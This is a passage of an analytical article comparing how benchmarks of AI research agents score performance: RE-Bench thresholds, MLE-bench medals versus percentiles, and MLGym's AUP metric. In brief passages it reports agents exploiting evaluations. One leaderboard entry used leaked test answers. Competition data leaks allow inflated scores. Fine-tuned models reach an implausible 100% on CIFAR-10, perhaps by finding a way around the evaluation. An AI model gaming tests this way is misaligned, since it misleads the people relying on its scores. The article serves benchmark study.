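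*REE* (Xuan, 2026) describes a newer benchmark with a similar design that also counts wins. It has 100 research problems from 23 scientific domains, each with a working starter solution and an established expert solution. Agents have up to 12 hours per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining established methods. On average, both were ahead within the first two hours.

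This result is much stronger than the early lead of 2024, because the agents overtook finished expert solutions rather than people who had worked for two hours. It does not show whether experts given another 12 hours would improve their solutions by more than the agents did. Answering that would require a comparison with timed human participants, like the one in RE-Bench.

The same generation of agents scores much lower when the upper reference is a perfect score. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) measures gap closed on 45 AI research and development tasks, using the best possible score, such as 100% accuracy or zero loss, as the upper reference. GPT-6.2 Astra closed the most, 29.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 closed between 25% and 26%. The tasks differ from those in REE, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But an agent can beat an expert by a wide margin and still be far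 from a perfect score, and no agent can score above 100% on this scale.

### What Google concluded from the scores

Google uses RE-Bench to judge whether its models are approaching dangerous levels of capability. One of these levels is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at a comparable cost. An "alert threshold" is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro substantially below the threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 1.27 was still too low to reach it.

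A model can match an expert's solutions on average and remain well below a warning level because, the company argues, RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do. A model that does well on this part may still be unable to do the rest, though one that does badly is unlikely to speed up the whole. Choosing the best of 16 attempts at a task with a clear score is also much easier than running a research program.

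The reassuring half of this argument applies only while scores are low. An average of 1.27 is hard to call low, so reassurance now has to come mostly from evidence about the work that RE-Bench leaves out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a "holistic assessment" of this kind, which concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that some components are being automated while humans remain involved.

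### Six tasks about language models

Zhang and colleagues object that six of RE-Bench's seven tasks concern language modeling. Only two of the seven competitions in MLRC-Bench do. Google leaves out two RE-Bench tasks, Finetune GPT-2 for QA and Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest. Both appear to be among the six, so four of the five tasks it keeps would also concern language modeling.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how the score is used. Google wants to know whether its models could take over building better language models, and for that purpose the concentration is mostly an advantage. It is a problem for anyone who takes an average above 1 as a sign that agents match experts in machine learning research generally. The agents' developers work on language models, so the agents may well be better at this kind of engineering than at other machine learning problems, such as forecasting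 rain.

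## MLE-bench: medal thresholds from Kaggle leaderboards

MLE-bench scores an agent by the medals it would have won in past Kaggle competitions, where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model. A medal cutoff depends on the results of all the competing teams, often more than a thousand, whereas MLRC-Bench and RE-Bench take their 100% mark from a single human solution.

### The competitions and their rebuilt tests

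Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from 75 finished Kaggle competitions. They started with 5,673, excluded the community competitions, which are less rigorously vetted, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to current engineering work. The selected tasks range from recognizing dog breeds to finding ink in ancient scrolls. They rated 22 of the 75 as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer. The 22 easiest also form MLE-bench Lite, a benchmark that is cheaper to run.

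The agent receives a competition's description and data, but no starter code. It normally has 24 hours and one GPU to produce a file of predictions for the test data. It can check that the file is valid but can't see the file's score, whereas Kaggle often lets people submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. The agent must train a model to make the predictions and may not look up other people's solutions.

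Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues moved part of the public training data, usually 10%, into a new test set. MLE-bench compares the agent's score on the new test set with human scores on the old one. MLRC-Bench avoids this mismatch where possible by rerunning the winner's solution on the new data, but rerunning every solution on a leaderboard is not feasible. Chan and colleagues instead checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on both test sets.

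MLE-bench expects scores on its new test sets to be comparable to Kaggle leaderboard scores on average, but the match can be looser on single tasks. The new test set for a kidney segmentation task has three samples, and the one for a scroll task has one. With so few samples, an agent can land on either side of a medal cutoff by luck.

Kaggle keeps two leaderboards for many competitions. The public one shows scores while the competition is running, and the private one determines the final ranking using test data that the public scores don't cover. MLE-bench uses the private leaderboard because competitors sometimes overfit their entries to the public one.

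### The medal rules

The cutoffs depend on the number of teams that entered:

| Medal | 0–99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 or more teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10 + 0.2% of teams | Top 10 + 0.2% of teams |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |

In a competition with 1,000 teams, gold goes to the top 12 (10 plus 0.2% of the teams), silver to the rest of the top 50, and bronze to the rest of the top 100.

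A smaller share of teams wins medals in larger competitions. In a competition with 50 teams, 20 win a medal, including five golds. With 1,000 teams, 10% win a medal and 1.2% win gold. The largest leaderboard in MLE-bench Lite has 4,539 teams, of which the top 19, or about 0.4%, win gold.

MLE-bench applies Kaggle's medal rules to an agent by converting the cutoff rank for each medal into a score. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which reuses some of the competitions, defines the gold cutoff as the score at the gold rank on the private leaderboard. An agent that reaches this score gets a gold medal. MLE-bench applies the rules to all 75 competitions, including those for which Kaggle gave no medals.

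The headline metric is the share of attempts that earn any medal, so a bronze counts the same as a gold. Chan and colleagues intended a perfect score to be hard to reach, and point out that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. But those nine could choose which competitions to enter, while an agent has to attempt all 75 in the benchmark.

### What a cutoff leaves out

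Three tasks from MLE-bench Lite show how much the medal cutoffs can vary. All three use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The last column shows how much of the gap between guessing (the starter baseline) and the gold cutoff (the upper reference) is closed by an entry at the bronze cutoff.

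| Competition | Bronze | Gold | Gap closed at the bronze cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histopathologic cancer detection | 0.9738 | 0.9835 | 98% |
| Aerial cactus identification | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 100% |
| Random Acts of Pizza | 0.6921 | 0.9791 | 40% |

In the cancer task, where models detect tumor tissue in microscope images, the median entry scored 0.9477. An agent that scores 0.9737 closes nearly three quarters of the gap between the median and gold but earns no medal, the same result as an agent that submits nothing. A score of 0.9738 would earn a medal and count as much as a gold.

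A mediocre agent would score almost as high as a medalist on gap closed here, because the median entry closes 93% of the gap between guessing and gold. The medal cutoff separates the two clearly.

The cactus task asks whether an aerial photo contains a cactus, and the median entry scored 0.9991. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) explains that all three medals require a perfect score because 150 of the 1,221 teams got one and only the top 122 places qualify for bronze or better. An agent can therefore win either gold or no medal. A submission that scored 0.99996 got no medal, although its score rounds to 1.0000.

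In Random Acts of Pizza, the model predicts which online requests for a free pizza succeeded. Bronze and gold are 0.287 apart, so "any medal" treats a modest model scoring 0.70 the same as a nearly perfect one. The gold cutoff is probably not a fair measure of skill, because the top teams may have found a leak in the data. According to OpenAI's *mle bench* page on GitHub, the data includes the username of the person who gave the pizza, which reveals whether the request succeeded. OpenAI thinks the benchmark should drop the competition, but has postponed all fixes until a second version to keep existing results comparable.

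### Results at launch in 2024

The best agent in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold for Kaggle competitions that repeatedly drafts, debugs and improves solutions. This agent won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. The table compares its results with the shares of teams that win medals under the rules for a 1,000-team competition.

| Result | o1-preview with AIDE | Teams in a field of 1,000 |
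|---|---|---|
| Gold | 9.4% | 1.2% |
| Silver | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Bronze | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Any medal | 16.9% | 10% |
| Above the median | 29.4% | 50% |

O1-preview beat the median much less often than a typical team does, but it won gold about eight times as often. More than half of its medals were gold, compared with 12% of medals in a competition with 1,000 teams. When its approach worked at all, it often outscored nearly every team on the leaderboard.

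The share of golds is probably high partly because agents can use newer methods than the original contestants had, as Chan and colleagues note. A pretrained model from 2023 may easily beat the best entries in a competition from 2013. Tasks where silver and bronze are impossible, such as the cactus task, also raise the share.

With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview's medal rate rose to 34.1%. Chan and colleagues estimated this from *n* attempts at each competition, of which *c* won a medal:

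pass@k = average over competitions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b attempts out of a, so the fraction is the chance that a random set of k attempts contains no medal. For example, o1-preview had 16 attempts per competition. If two of them won a medal, a random attempt has a 12.5% chance of being one of those two, and a random set of eight has a 77% chance of including at least one of them.

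If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight attempts would have brought a medal in about 77% of them, rather than 34.1%. Its medals must therefore have come mostly from the same minority of competitions, and extra attempts didn't help much with the rest. Reaching 34.1% also requires someone to pick out the winning attempt, which the agent couldn't do reliably because it never sees its test score.

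The scaffold mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands (a general-purpose scaffold), and 0.8% with MLAB. MLAB often quit within minutes or filled the model's memory with long files. MLRC-Bench used MLAB for all its main results, so a better scaffold might have raised those scores considerably.

### Current results

The best agents now win medals in more than three quarters of attempts. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the highest rate, 78.2%, with six hours per competition. Its system alternates between two agents that share files. Each agent runs at most five experiments before handing over to the other, which continues with an empty memory.

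The agent in *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reached 76.0% in 48 hours. It keeps an explicit list of what is holding its solution back. The paper also compiles results for other systems, including those from *ScienceFlow* (2026) and *MLEvolve* (2026). The table shows the strongest ones and MARS+, an earlier system. A dash means no figure is available.

| Agent | Hours per competition | Gold (%) | Above median (%) | Any medal (%) |
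|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanize MLE Agents | 6 | – | – | 78.2 |
| Pro² Agent | 48 | 25.3 | 84.0 | 76.0 |
| Pro² Agent | 24 | 24.0 | 84.0 | 70.7 |
| AIBuildAI-2 | 24 | – | – | 70.7 |
| ScienceFlow | 24 | – | – | 70.2 |
| MLEvolve | 12 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 65.3 |
| MARS+ | 24 | 33.8 | 74.2 | 62.7 |

Pro² Agent wins more medals overall than MLEvolve and MARS+, but it wins gold in only about a quarter of competitions, compared with about a third for the other two. Chen and colleagues attribute Pro² Agent's overall lead to bronze and silver medals on tasks where other agents don't compete well.

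OpenAI's official leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from February 2026, has lower figures. The top entry, Disarray, has a medal rate of 77.8%, but OpenAI marks it as having used leaked test answers. The best unmarked entries, MLEvolve with an older model and PiEvolve, both have 61.3%. Chen and colleagues follow the official leaderboard in excluding submissions that used feedback from the test set, and Disarray doesn't appear in their comparison.

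OpenAI lists four competitions whose data reveals some or all of the answers. An agent that exploited all four could gain up to 5.3 percentage points, about the same as the difference between Pro² Agent's 24-hour and 48-hour results.

Small differences between the top agents don't mean much for other reasons too. Pro² Agent ran each competition once per time limit, and the longer limit gained it four medals, 57 instead of 53. OpenAI recommends averaging over at least three runs. *Praxist* (2026) keeps its results apart from the public leaderboard because they come from single runs and because the leaderboard entries come from different setups. The systems in the table also differ in their language models and hardware.

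The scaffold's role seems to have changed since 2024. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 16 of the competitions. It won medals in 77.1% of attempts with its developer's general scaffold, and in 37.5% to 68.8% with three scaffolds built for machine learning tasks, even though those scaffolds had two to four times as long to run. With the previous version of the model, two of the three specialized scaffolds did better than the general one.

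### The case for leaderboard percentile

Several research groups prefer the leaderboard percentile. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, calculate it as

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank. First place gets 100 and last place gets 0. In a field of 1,000, the last gold medalist gets 98.9 and the last bronze medalist 90.1.

The main argument against medals is that they hide progress on hard tasks. An agent that moves from the 5th to the 55th percentile has improved a great deal but still has no medal. Near a cutoff, a tiny and possibly random change in the score determines the medal result.

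Ko and colleagues make a similar case with data from 306 submissions. They ran six versions of an agent three times each on 17 tasks from MLE-bench Lite. The submissions won 31 gold medals, 17 of them on one task, detecting insults in online comments. Only 50 teams had entered that competition, so a place in the top five was enough for gold. Since 17 of the 18 submissions to that task won gold, it hardly helped to tell the six versions apart. Twelve of the 17 tasks yielded no gold medals, and nine yielded no medals.

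Gold rate and mean percentile ranked two versions of the agent in opposite orders. The basic agent won gold in 11.8% of its attempts and a version named Fusion in 5.9%, but Fusion had the higher mean percentile, 47.2 against 36.9. Fusion produced valid submissions more often, and an invalid submission counts as zero.

This evidence is stronger against the gold rate than against MLE-bench's headline metric, the any-medal rate. Of all 67 medals, the insults task supplied 17, or a quarter, and the basic agent and Fusion tied with 11 each. The agents were also weak, since a small language model wrote their code. For an agent that wins medals in 78% of attempts, the larger problem is that the any-medal rate counts all those successes the same.

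Hambardzumyan and colleagues' own comparison involves stronger agents. It covers 30 of the competitions, with 24 hours for each:

| Measure | CobraAgent | AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any medal | 78.9% | 72.2% |
| Silver or gold | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| Gold | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Mean percentile | 72.7 | 81.5 |

CobraAgent wins more medals, but AIRA2 is ahead on every other measure. If both agents' medal-winning attempts averaged the 90th percentile, CobraAgent's remaining attempts would have averaged about the 8th percentile and AIRA2's about the 59th. That would mean CobraAgent either wins a medal or fails badly, while AIRA2 usually does at least respectably. However, AIRA2 had the advantage of using eight GPUs, while CobraAgent used one.

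Other benchmarks and agents use variants of the percentile. *MLEvolve* reports a "beat ratio", the average share of human competitors that an agent surpasses, alongside its medal rates. MLE-Dojo, another benchmark of Kaggle competitions, uses HumanRank, as does *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026). HumanRank averages 1 − p/N over the public and private leaderboards, where p is the agent's position among N submissions. Half of the score therefore depends on the public leaderboard, which Chan and colleagues avoided because of overfitting. MLE-Dojo also reports AUP, the area under a performance profile, which compares agents with one another.

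### What speaks for medals

Percentile ranks can exaggerate small differences in score when many teams have similar scores. In a task on converting written English to its spoken form, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th, so a gain of 2.6 percentage points in accuracy raises the rank by 41 percentile points. OpenAI lists three other competitions where the top score is barely better than the median. In those, small random differences in score can move an agent past hundreds of teams.

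Near the top, by contrast, the last bronze medalist in a field of 1,000 is within ten percentile points of the winner. An agent could therefore raise its mean percentile more by fixing a few invalid submissions than by turning every bronze into a gold. Which improvement matters more depends on whether one wants a dependable agent or one that can match the best people.

Unlike a percentile, a medal also depends on how many teams entered. An entry that beats 90% of the others wins gold in a field of 50 but is borderline for bronze in a field of 4,539. Chan and colleagues argue that this adjustment should make a given medal represent a similar achievement in every competition. Whether Kaggle's rules adjust by the right amount depends on how much the best scores improve as more teams enter.

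The other advantage is that people in the field know what a medal represents. Kaggle requires five gold medals for its Grandmaster title, and o1-preview averaged seven per run of the benchmark. Chan and colleagues add that this doesn't make it a Grandmaster, because the test sets were altered, agents have newer methods available, and some of the competitions never gave medals. But an engineer learns more from "seven gold medals" than from "a mean percentile of 60", and the medal standard existed before anyone tested an agent.

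### Gap measures on the same competitions

Chan and colleagues used a gap-closure measure when they checked for contamination, the possibility that a model does well because it saw a competition's solutions in training. They estimated GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition from the probability it gave to the words of the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. They then compared that familiarity with how much of the gap GPT-4o closed between Kaggle's sample submission (the starter baseline) and the gold cutoff (the upper reference).

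Medal rates would have been a poor way to test whether GPT-4o scored higher on competitions it was more familiar with. It won so few medals that most competitions would have had the same result regardless of familiarity. Chan and colleagues used the gap scale instead and found no correlation between familiarity and score. When they rewrote the descriptions to disguise the competitions, GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They caution that this doesn't rule out contamination in later models.

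For Pro² Agent, Chen and colleagues use a different pair of fixed points, the median and the bronze cutoff. Their "normalized bronze gap" is the remaining distance to bronze divided by the distance between the median and bronze. It equals 1 at the median and 0 at bronze, and is negative for scores better than bronze. On MLE-bench Lite, the first complete solutions of MARS, a simpler version of MARS+, averaged 0.96, while those of Pro² Agent averaged −0.57.

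Such averages can depend heavily on tasks where the median and bronze scores are close. In the cactus task, they are 0.0009 apart. A classifier with an AUC of 0.99, which is excellent by most standards, would have a bronze gap of about 11 there, which would add 0.5 to the average over the 22 tasks. In the medal rate, it would count as one miss out of 22.

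## MLGym: scores relative to the best agent compared

*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 13 tasks and ranked them by AUP, the area under the performance profile. MLGym scores agents only against one another because its tasks have a starter baseline but no top human entry, and a gap-closed percentage needs both.

Scoring agents against the best agent compared fits MLGym's purpose. Nathani and colleagues divide research ability into six levels, and MLGym covers Level 1, improving on baseline code that is not the state of the art. Matching the best human result is Level 2. A human reference would also be hard to find for some tasks. In the three game tasks, the agent writes a strategy to play against the benchmark's own simple opponent program, so there is no outside record to compare with.

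The table lists the tasks with the best result that any of the five models reached.

| Task | Metric | Starter baseline | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | R² (fit of the predictions) | 0.880 | 0.931 | o1-preview |
| CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy | 0.497 | 0.895 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fashion MNIST images | Accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Image captions | BLEU (overlap with human captions) | 0.279 | 0.298 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
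| Language inference | Accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Language modeling | Loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 | o1-preview |
| Maze navigation | Average return | 15.7 | 48.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Mountain Car | Average reward | 33.8 | 96.3 | o1-preview |
| Breakout | Average score | 48.8 | 71.4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | Seconds (lower is better) | 16.2 | 13.7 | o1-preview |
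| Prisoner's Dilemma | Average reward | 2.372 | 2.632 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Battle of the Sexes | Average reward | 1.023 | 1.444 | o1-preview |
| Colonel Blotto | Average reward | −0.248 | 0.576 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Each model had four runs of up to 50 steps per task. The agent could check its score on the test set any number of times during a run, which MLRC-Bench and MLE-bench don't allow. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning to the test data.

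### From ratios to an area

Nathani and colleagues decided against averaging raw scores, which are on different scales, and against averaging ranks, which can unfairly penalize an agent that solves a task but ties with others that also solve it. They chose performance profiles instead, which they compute as follows:

1. On each task, divide the agent's result by the best result of any agent in the comparison. The best agent gets a ratio of 1, and an agent that takes twice as long gets 2.
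2. If higher is better, as with accuracy, turn the fraction upside down and divide the best result by the agent's. A larger ratio then always means a worse result.
3. If an agent produces no valid solution or doesn't beat the starter baseline, give it 1.05 times the baseline's own ratio.
4. For each factor, count the share of tasks on which the agent's ratio is no larger than that factor. Plotting this share gives the performance profile, a curve that climbs from the share of tasks the agent wins to 100%.
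5. Measure the area under the curve up to a cutoff.

In symbols, r is the ratio for agent *m* on task *t*, and the horizontal axis τ is logarithmic:

ρ_m(τ) = share of tasks with log₁₀ r_t,m ≤ τ

AUP_m = ∫ ρ_m(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 to τ = τ_max

The cutoff τ_max is the smallest τ at which every agent's curve has reached 100%. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so going from 1 to 2 times the best result lowers the score as much as going from 2 to 4 times.

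The lower limit of 1 seems to be a mistake. It would be right for plain ratios, but log₁₀ of a ratio of 1 is 0, so the area has to start at 0 to include the results closest to the best. The published scores are consistent with starting at 0.

With that start, the area reduces to simple arithmetic. A task adds to the curve from its own log ratio up to the cutoff, so

AUP = τ_max − average of log₁₀ r over the tasks

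The AUP is τ_max minus the agent's average logarithmic distance from the best agent on each task, so an agent that was best on every task would score exactly τ_max. For metrics where higher is better, the ratio is the best agent's score divided by the agent's own score. This is the inverse of the share of the top score, with the best agent in place of a human. The calculation does not subtract the baseline.

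### Three agents, then a fourth

Suppose that agents A, B and C attempt two tasks, one scored by running time and one by accuracy.

| Agent | Time | Accuracy | Time ratio | Accuracy ratio | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 s | 50% | 1 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 200 s | 80% | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| C | 500 s | 64% | 5 | 1.25 | 0.30 |

The largest ratio is 5, for C, so the cutoff is log₁₀ 5, or 0.70. A's curve starts at 50%, because A wins one of the two tasks, and rises to 100% at log₁₀ 1.6, or 0.20. The area under the curve is 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.50 = 0.60.

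Adding a much stronger agent, D, with a time of 10 seconds and 96% accuracy, increases all of the other three agents' ratios, even though their programs haven't changed.

| Agent | Time ratio | Accuracy ratio | AUP without D | AUP with D | Cutoff fixed at 2, without D | Cutoff fixed at 2, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.92 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.90 | 1.36 |
| B | 20 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 1.01 | 1.85 | 1.31 |
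| C | 50 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| D | 1 | 1 | – | 1.70 | – | 2.00 |

Under the published rule, the AUPs of A, B and C rise by 0.46, even though all three are now much further behind the best agent. They rise because C's ratio of 50 moves the cutoff from 0.70 to 1.70, which adds more area than the larger ratios remove. With a fixed cutoff, the same three scores fall by 0.54. Readers therefore can't interpret an AUP of 1.06 without knowing the cutoff and which agents were compared.

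The differences between the agents do not change, because adding D multiplies every agent's ratio on a task by the same factor. A stays 0.05 ahead of B in all four columns.

### What the five models scored

Nathani and colleagues report two AUPs per model. "Best attempt" uses the best score an agent achieved at any point in its four runs, and "best submission" uses the best of the four final solutions. They interpret the first as the ceiling of an agent's ability and the second as its ability to keep track of its best solution and submit it.

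The last column, calculated from the raw scores, gives the geometric mean of each model's ratios for its best attempts.

| Model | AUP, best attempt | AUP, best submission | Tasks won, best attempt | Average factor behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.150 | 1.176 | 5 | 1.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.142 | 1.135 | 5 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.140 | 1.125 | 2 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.015 | 1.039 | 1 | 1.53 |
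| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.029 | 0 | 1.58 |

A cutoff of about 1.199 reproduces all ten AUPs to within 0.001. The source of this number is unclear, since the largest ratio among the best attempts, 13.4, would give a cutoff of 1.13.

Because of this constant, expressing one agent's AUP as a percentage of another's is misleading. Nathani and colleagues recommend Gemini 1.5 Pro as the best value because it reached 99% of o1-preview's AUP at about a ninth of the cost. By the same calculation, GPT-4o reached 87%, although it won no task and failed to beat the baseline on four. Raising the cutoff by one unit would increase that 87% to 93% without changing any result.

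Three models score higher for their submissions than for their best attempts, even though an agent can't submit anything better than its best attempt. Their raw scores did not improve. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops among several battlefields, Claude reached an average reward of 0.576 in one attempt but submitted a strategy worth only 0.228. The best submission was then o1-preview's 0.247, so o1-preview's ratio on this task fell from 2.3 to 1, which accounts for the whole rise in its AUP. This is the reverse of the invented example, because the others' scores went up when one agent got worse.

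The order of the top three also depends on small choices in the method, such as the penalty for failed runs. On image captions, o1-preview scored 0.135, less than half the baseline's 0.279, but under this penalty the result counts as only slightly worse than the baseline. If every valid result of the top three counted at its actual ratio, Claude would lead o1-preview by 1.132 to 1.127.

The rule usefully limits how much one bad task can affect an agent's overall score. GPT-4o averaged −216 on Mountain Car, and a negative ratio has no logarithm. But the rule also hides the difference between a slightly worse program and a useless one.

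Some metrics, such as the reward in Colonel Blotto, have no true zero. Claude's reward of 0.576 is 13.4 times Llama's 0.043, and this ratio accounts for nearly half of Llama's total distance from the best agents. Adding 1 to every reward wouldn't change the game, but it would cut the ratio to 1.5. With the cutoff unchanged, it would also put Gemini ahead of Claude, 1.160 to 1.142.

These choices don't affect the main division. On either measure, o1-preview, Claude and Gemini are well ahead of Llama and GPT-4o.

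How the agents improved on the baselines matters more for judging their research ability. Nathani and colleagues found that they usually did so by finding better hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as the learning rate. The agents did not produce new hypotheses, algorithms or model designs. Half of all their actions were edits to files. These findings describe models from 2024. An AUP could not have shown how the agents improved, since a better learning rate and a new algorithm count the same if they lead to the same score.

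### From optimization software to AI agents

Performance profiles come from the testing of optimization software, programs ("solvers") that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. Dolan and Moré used them to compare solvers by computing time in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002). According to *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017), they were not quite the first to draw such graphs, but their paper made them mainstream. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) notes that profiles are still among the field's most widely used tools.

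A full curve can show both how often a solver is fastest and how many problems it solves, which a single number can't. In one of Dolan and Moré's comparisons, the solver LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of a set of control and estimation problems. SNOPT was fastest less often but solved over 90% of the problems, so it would have been the better choice for a user who mainly wanted an answer.

The AutoML Decathlon, a competition for programs that build machine learning models automatically, later summarized each curve by the area under it. Nathani and colleagues adopted this measure, the AUP, because a set of curves doesn't directly give a ranking.

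The best-known objection is that profiles can mislead readers about every solver except the best one. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, tested three solvers on 207 problems. One, mi35, had the lowest curve for all factors up to 5, so it looked like the worst. When they removed the leading solver and redrew the curves, mi35 beat the other remaining solver for all factors up to 10.

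They reproduced the effect with five problems and three invented solvers, A, B and C. A is the best solver on four of the five problems. The table gives the ratios of B and C to the best solver on each problem, with and without A in the comparison.

| Problem | B, with A | C, with A | B, without A | C, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
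| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

With all three solvers in the comparison, B comes within a factor of 2 of the best on two of the five problems and C on three, so C looks better. Without A, B comes within a factor of 2 on all five and C still on three, so B looks better, even though neither solver's results have changed. Gould and Scott suggest repeatedly removing the leader and redrawing the curves until only two solvers remain.

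Dolan and Moré favor profiles because a few very hard problems can dominate an average, and ranks lose the size of the differences. A profile keeps the sizes, and changing the results on one of *n* problems moves it by at most 1/*n* at any point. It can also include problems that some solver failed to solve. MLGym has only 13 tasks, though, so one task can still move a profile by nearly 8 percentage points.

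The AUP is less vulnerable to Gould and Scott's objection than the curves are. Removing the best solver divides every remaining agent's ratio on a problem by the same number, which subtracts the same amount from the logarithm of each ratio. In the example, B's average log ratio is 0.19 lower than C's with or without A, so B ranks ahead by AUP either way. The choice of other agents therefore affects each agent's AUP but not the ranking, as long as the cutoff lies beyond every ratio and the penalty for failures scales with the best result, as MLGym's does.

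However, the area protects less against extreme tasks than the profile does. A curve shows only whether an agent is within a given factor, while the area also depends on how far outside it the agent is, as Llama's result on Colonel Blotto shows.

### A high AUP with a large shortfall

The AUP does not measure how good the best agent is. Even if every agent does poorly, the best one on each task gets a ratio of 1, and an agent that matches the best result on every task gets the highest possible score. For example, MLGym counts Claude's 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a perfect result. By 2020, researchers using larger models and additional training data had built classifiers that were more than 99% accurate, making less than a tenth as many mistakes as Claude's.

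Adding such a classifier to the comparison would raise Claude's ratio from 1 to 1.11, which would lower its AUP by only about 0.003 at a fixed cutoff. The missing human reference is therefore only part of the problem, because a ratio of accuracies makes the remaining gap look small even when a human reference is included.

*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 50 competitions from its Kaggle benchmark. It reported AUP alongside HumanRank, the share of human competitors that an agent beats, so AUP can be compared with human results on the same tasks. It also reported Elo ratings, which depend only on which model wins each pairwise comparison.

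Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest AUP in all four task categories. It beat 62% of the human competitors in the category taken from MLE-bench Lite, but only 38% to 43% in the other three, where it therefore did worse than the typical competitor.

The two measures can also rank agents differently. In the tabular competitions, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest AUP of all eight models, 0.678, but the second-highest HumanRank, 38%. GPT-4o-mini had a higher AUP, 0.724, but beat only 15% of people. There were ten tabular competitions, so a result three times worse on one of them would lower an AUP by about 0.05, enough to explain the order. Qiang and colleagues warn that differences in raw scales can make AUPs hard to compare.

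They also changed how the metric handles failures. A model without a valid score gets twice the worst valid ratio on that task, whereas MLGym gives it the baseline's ratio plus 5%. They cap ratios at 100 so that a few extreme values can't dominate.

The new penalty is harsher, which seems reasonable for agents that submit nothing, but it weakens the defense against Gould and Scott's objection. If the worst valid ratio is 1.5, a failed run counts as 3. If someone adds a poor agent with a ratio of 20, the same failed run counts as 40. The model that failed can then fall behind models it used to beat, even though none of their results have changed.

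### Before and after training

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, use MLGym's tasks and AUP to measure whether training improves a model. They had GPT-5 generate 555 practice tasks and try to solve them repeatedly, then fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on its successful attempts. Average AUP rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion model and 5.9% for the 14-billion model.

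The metric works well for comparing two versions of one model, since the difference between two AUPs is its most stable part. A percentage gain, however, depends on the arbitrary constant. The 8-billion-parameter model's AUP rose from 0.892 to 0.973. If the calculation follows MLGym's formula, this difference of 0.081 means the model's results improved by a factor of about 1.2 on average, whatever the cutoff.

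The AUPs are much less stable. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scores 0.892 in this comparison and 1.020 in another, where Cai and colleagues test models trained on output from Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-5. Its task results are nearly identical in both, so they appear to come from the same runs. The score is most likely higher in the second comparison because the other models were different. The 0.13 difference is larger than the gain from training.

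Several of the fine-tuned models reach 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is implausible for agents of this size and suggests that the evaluation is flawed or that the agents found a way around it. Such a score also affects the other agents' relative scores, because it becomes the best result they are compared against.

Cai and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of runs that beat the starter baseline. Each agent's pass rate depends only on its own runs and the baseline, so one agent's false record on CIFAR-10 can't lower another's pass rate.

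## ResearchGym, AIRS-Bench and the NanoGPT speedrun: published records as the upper reference

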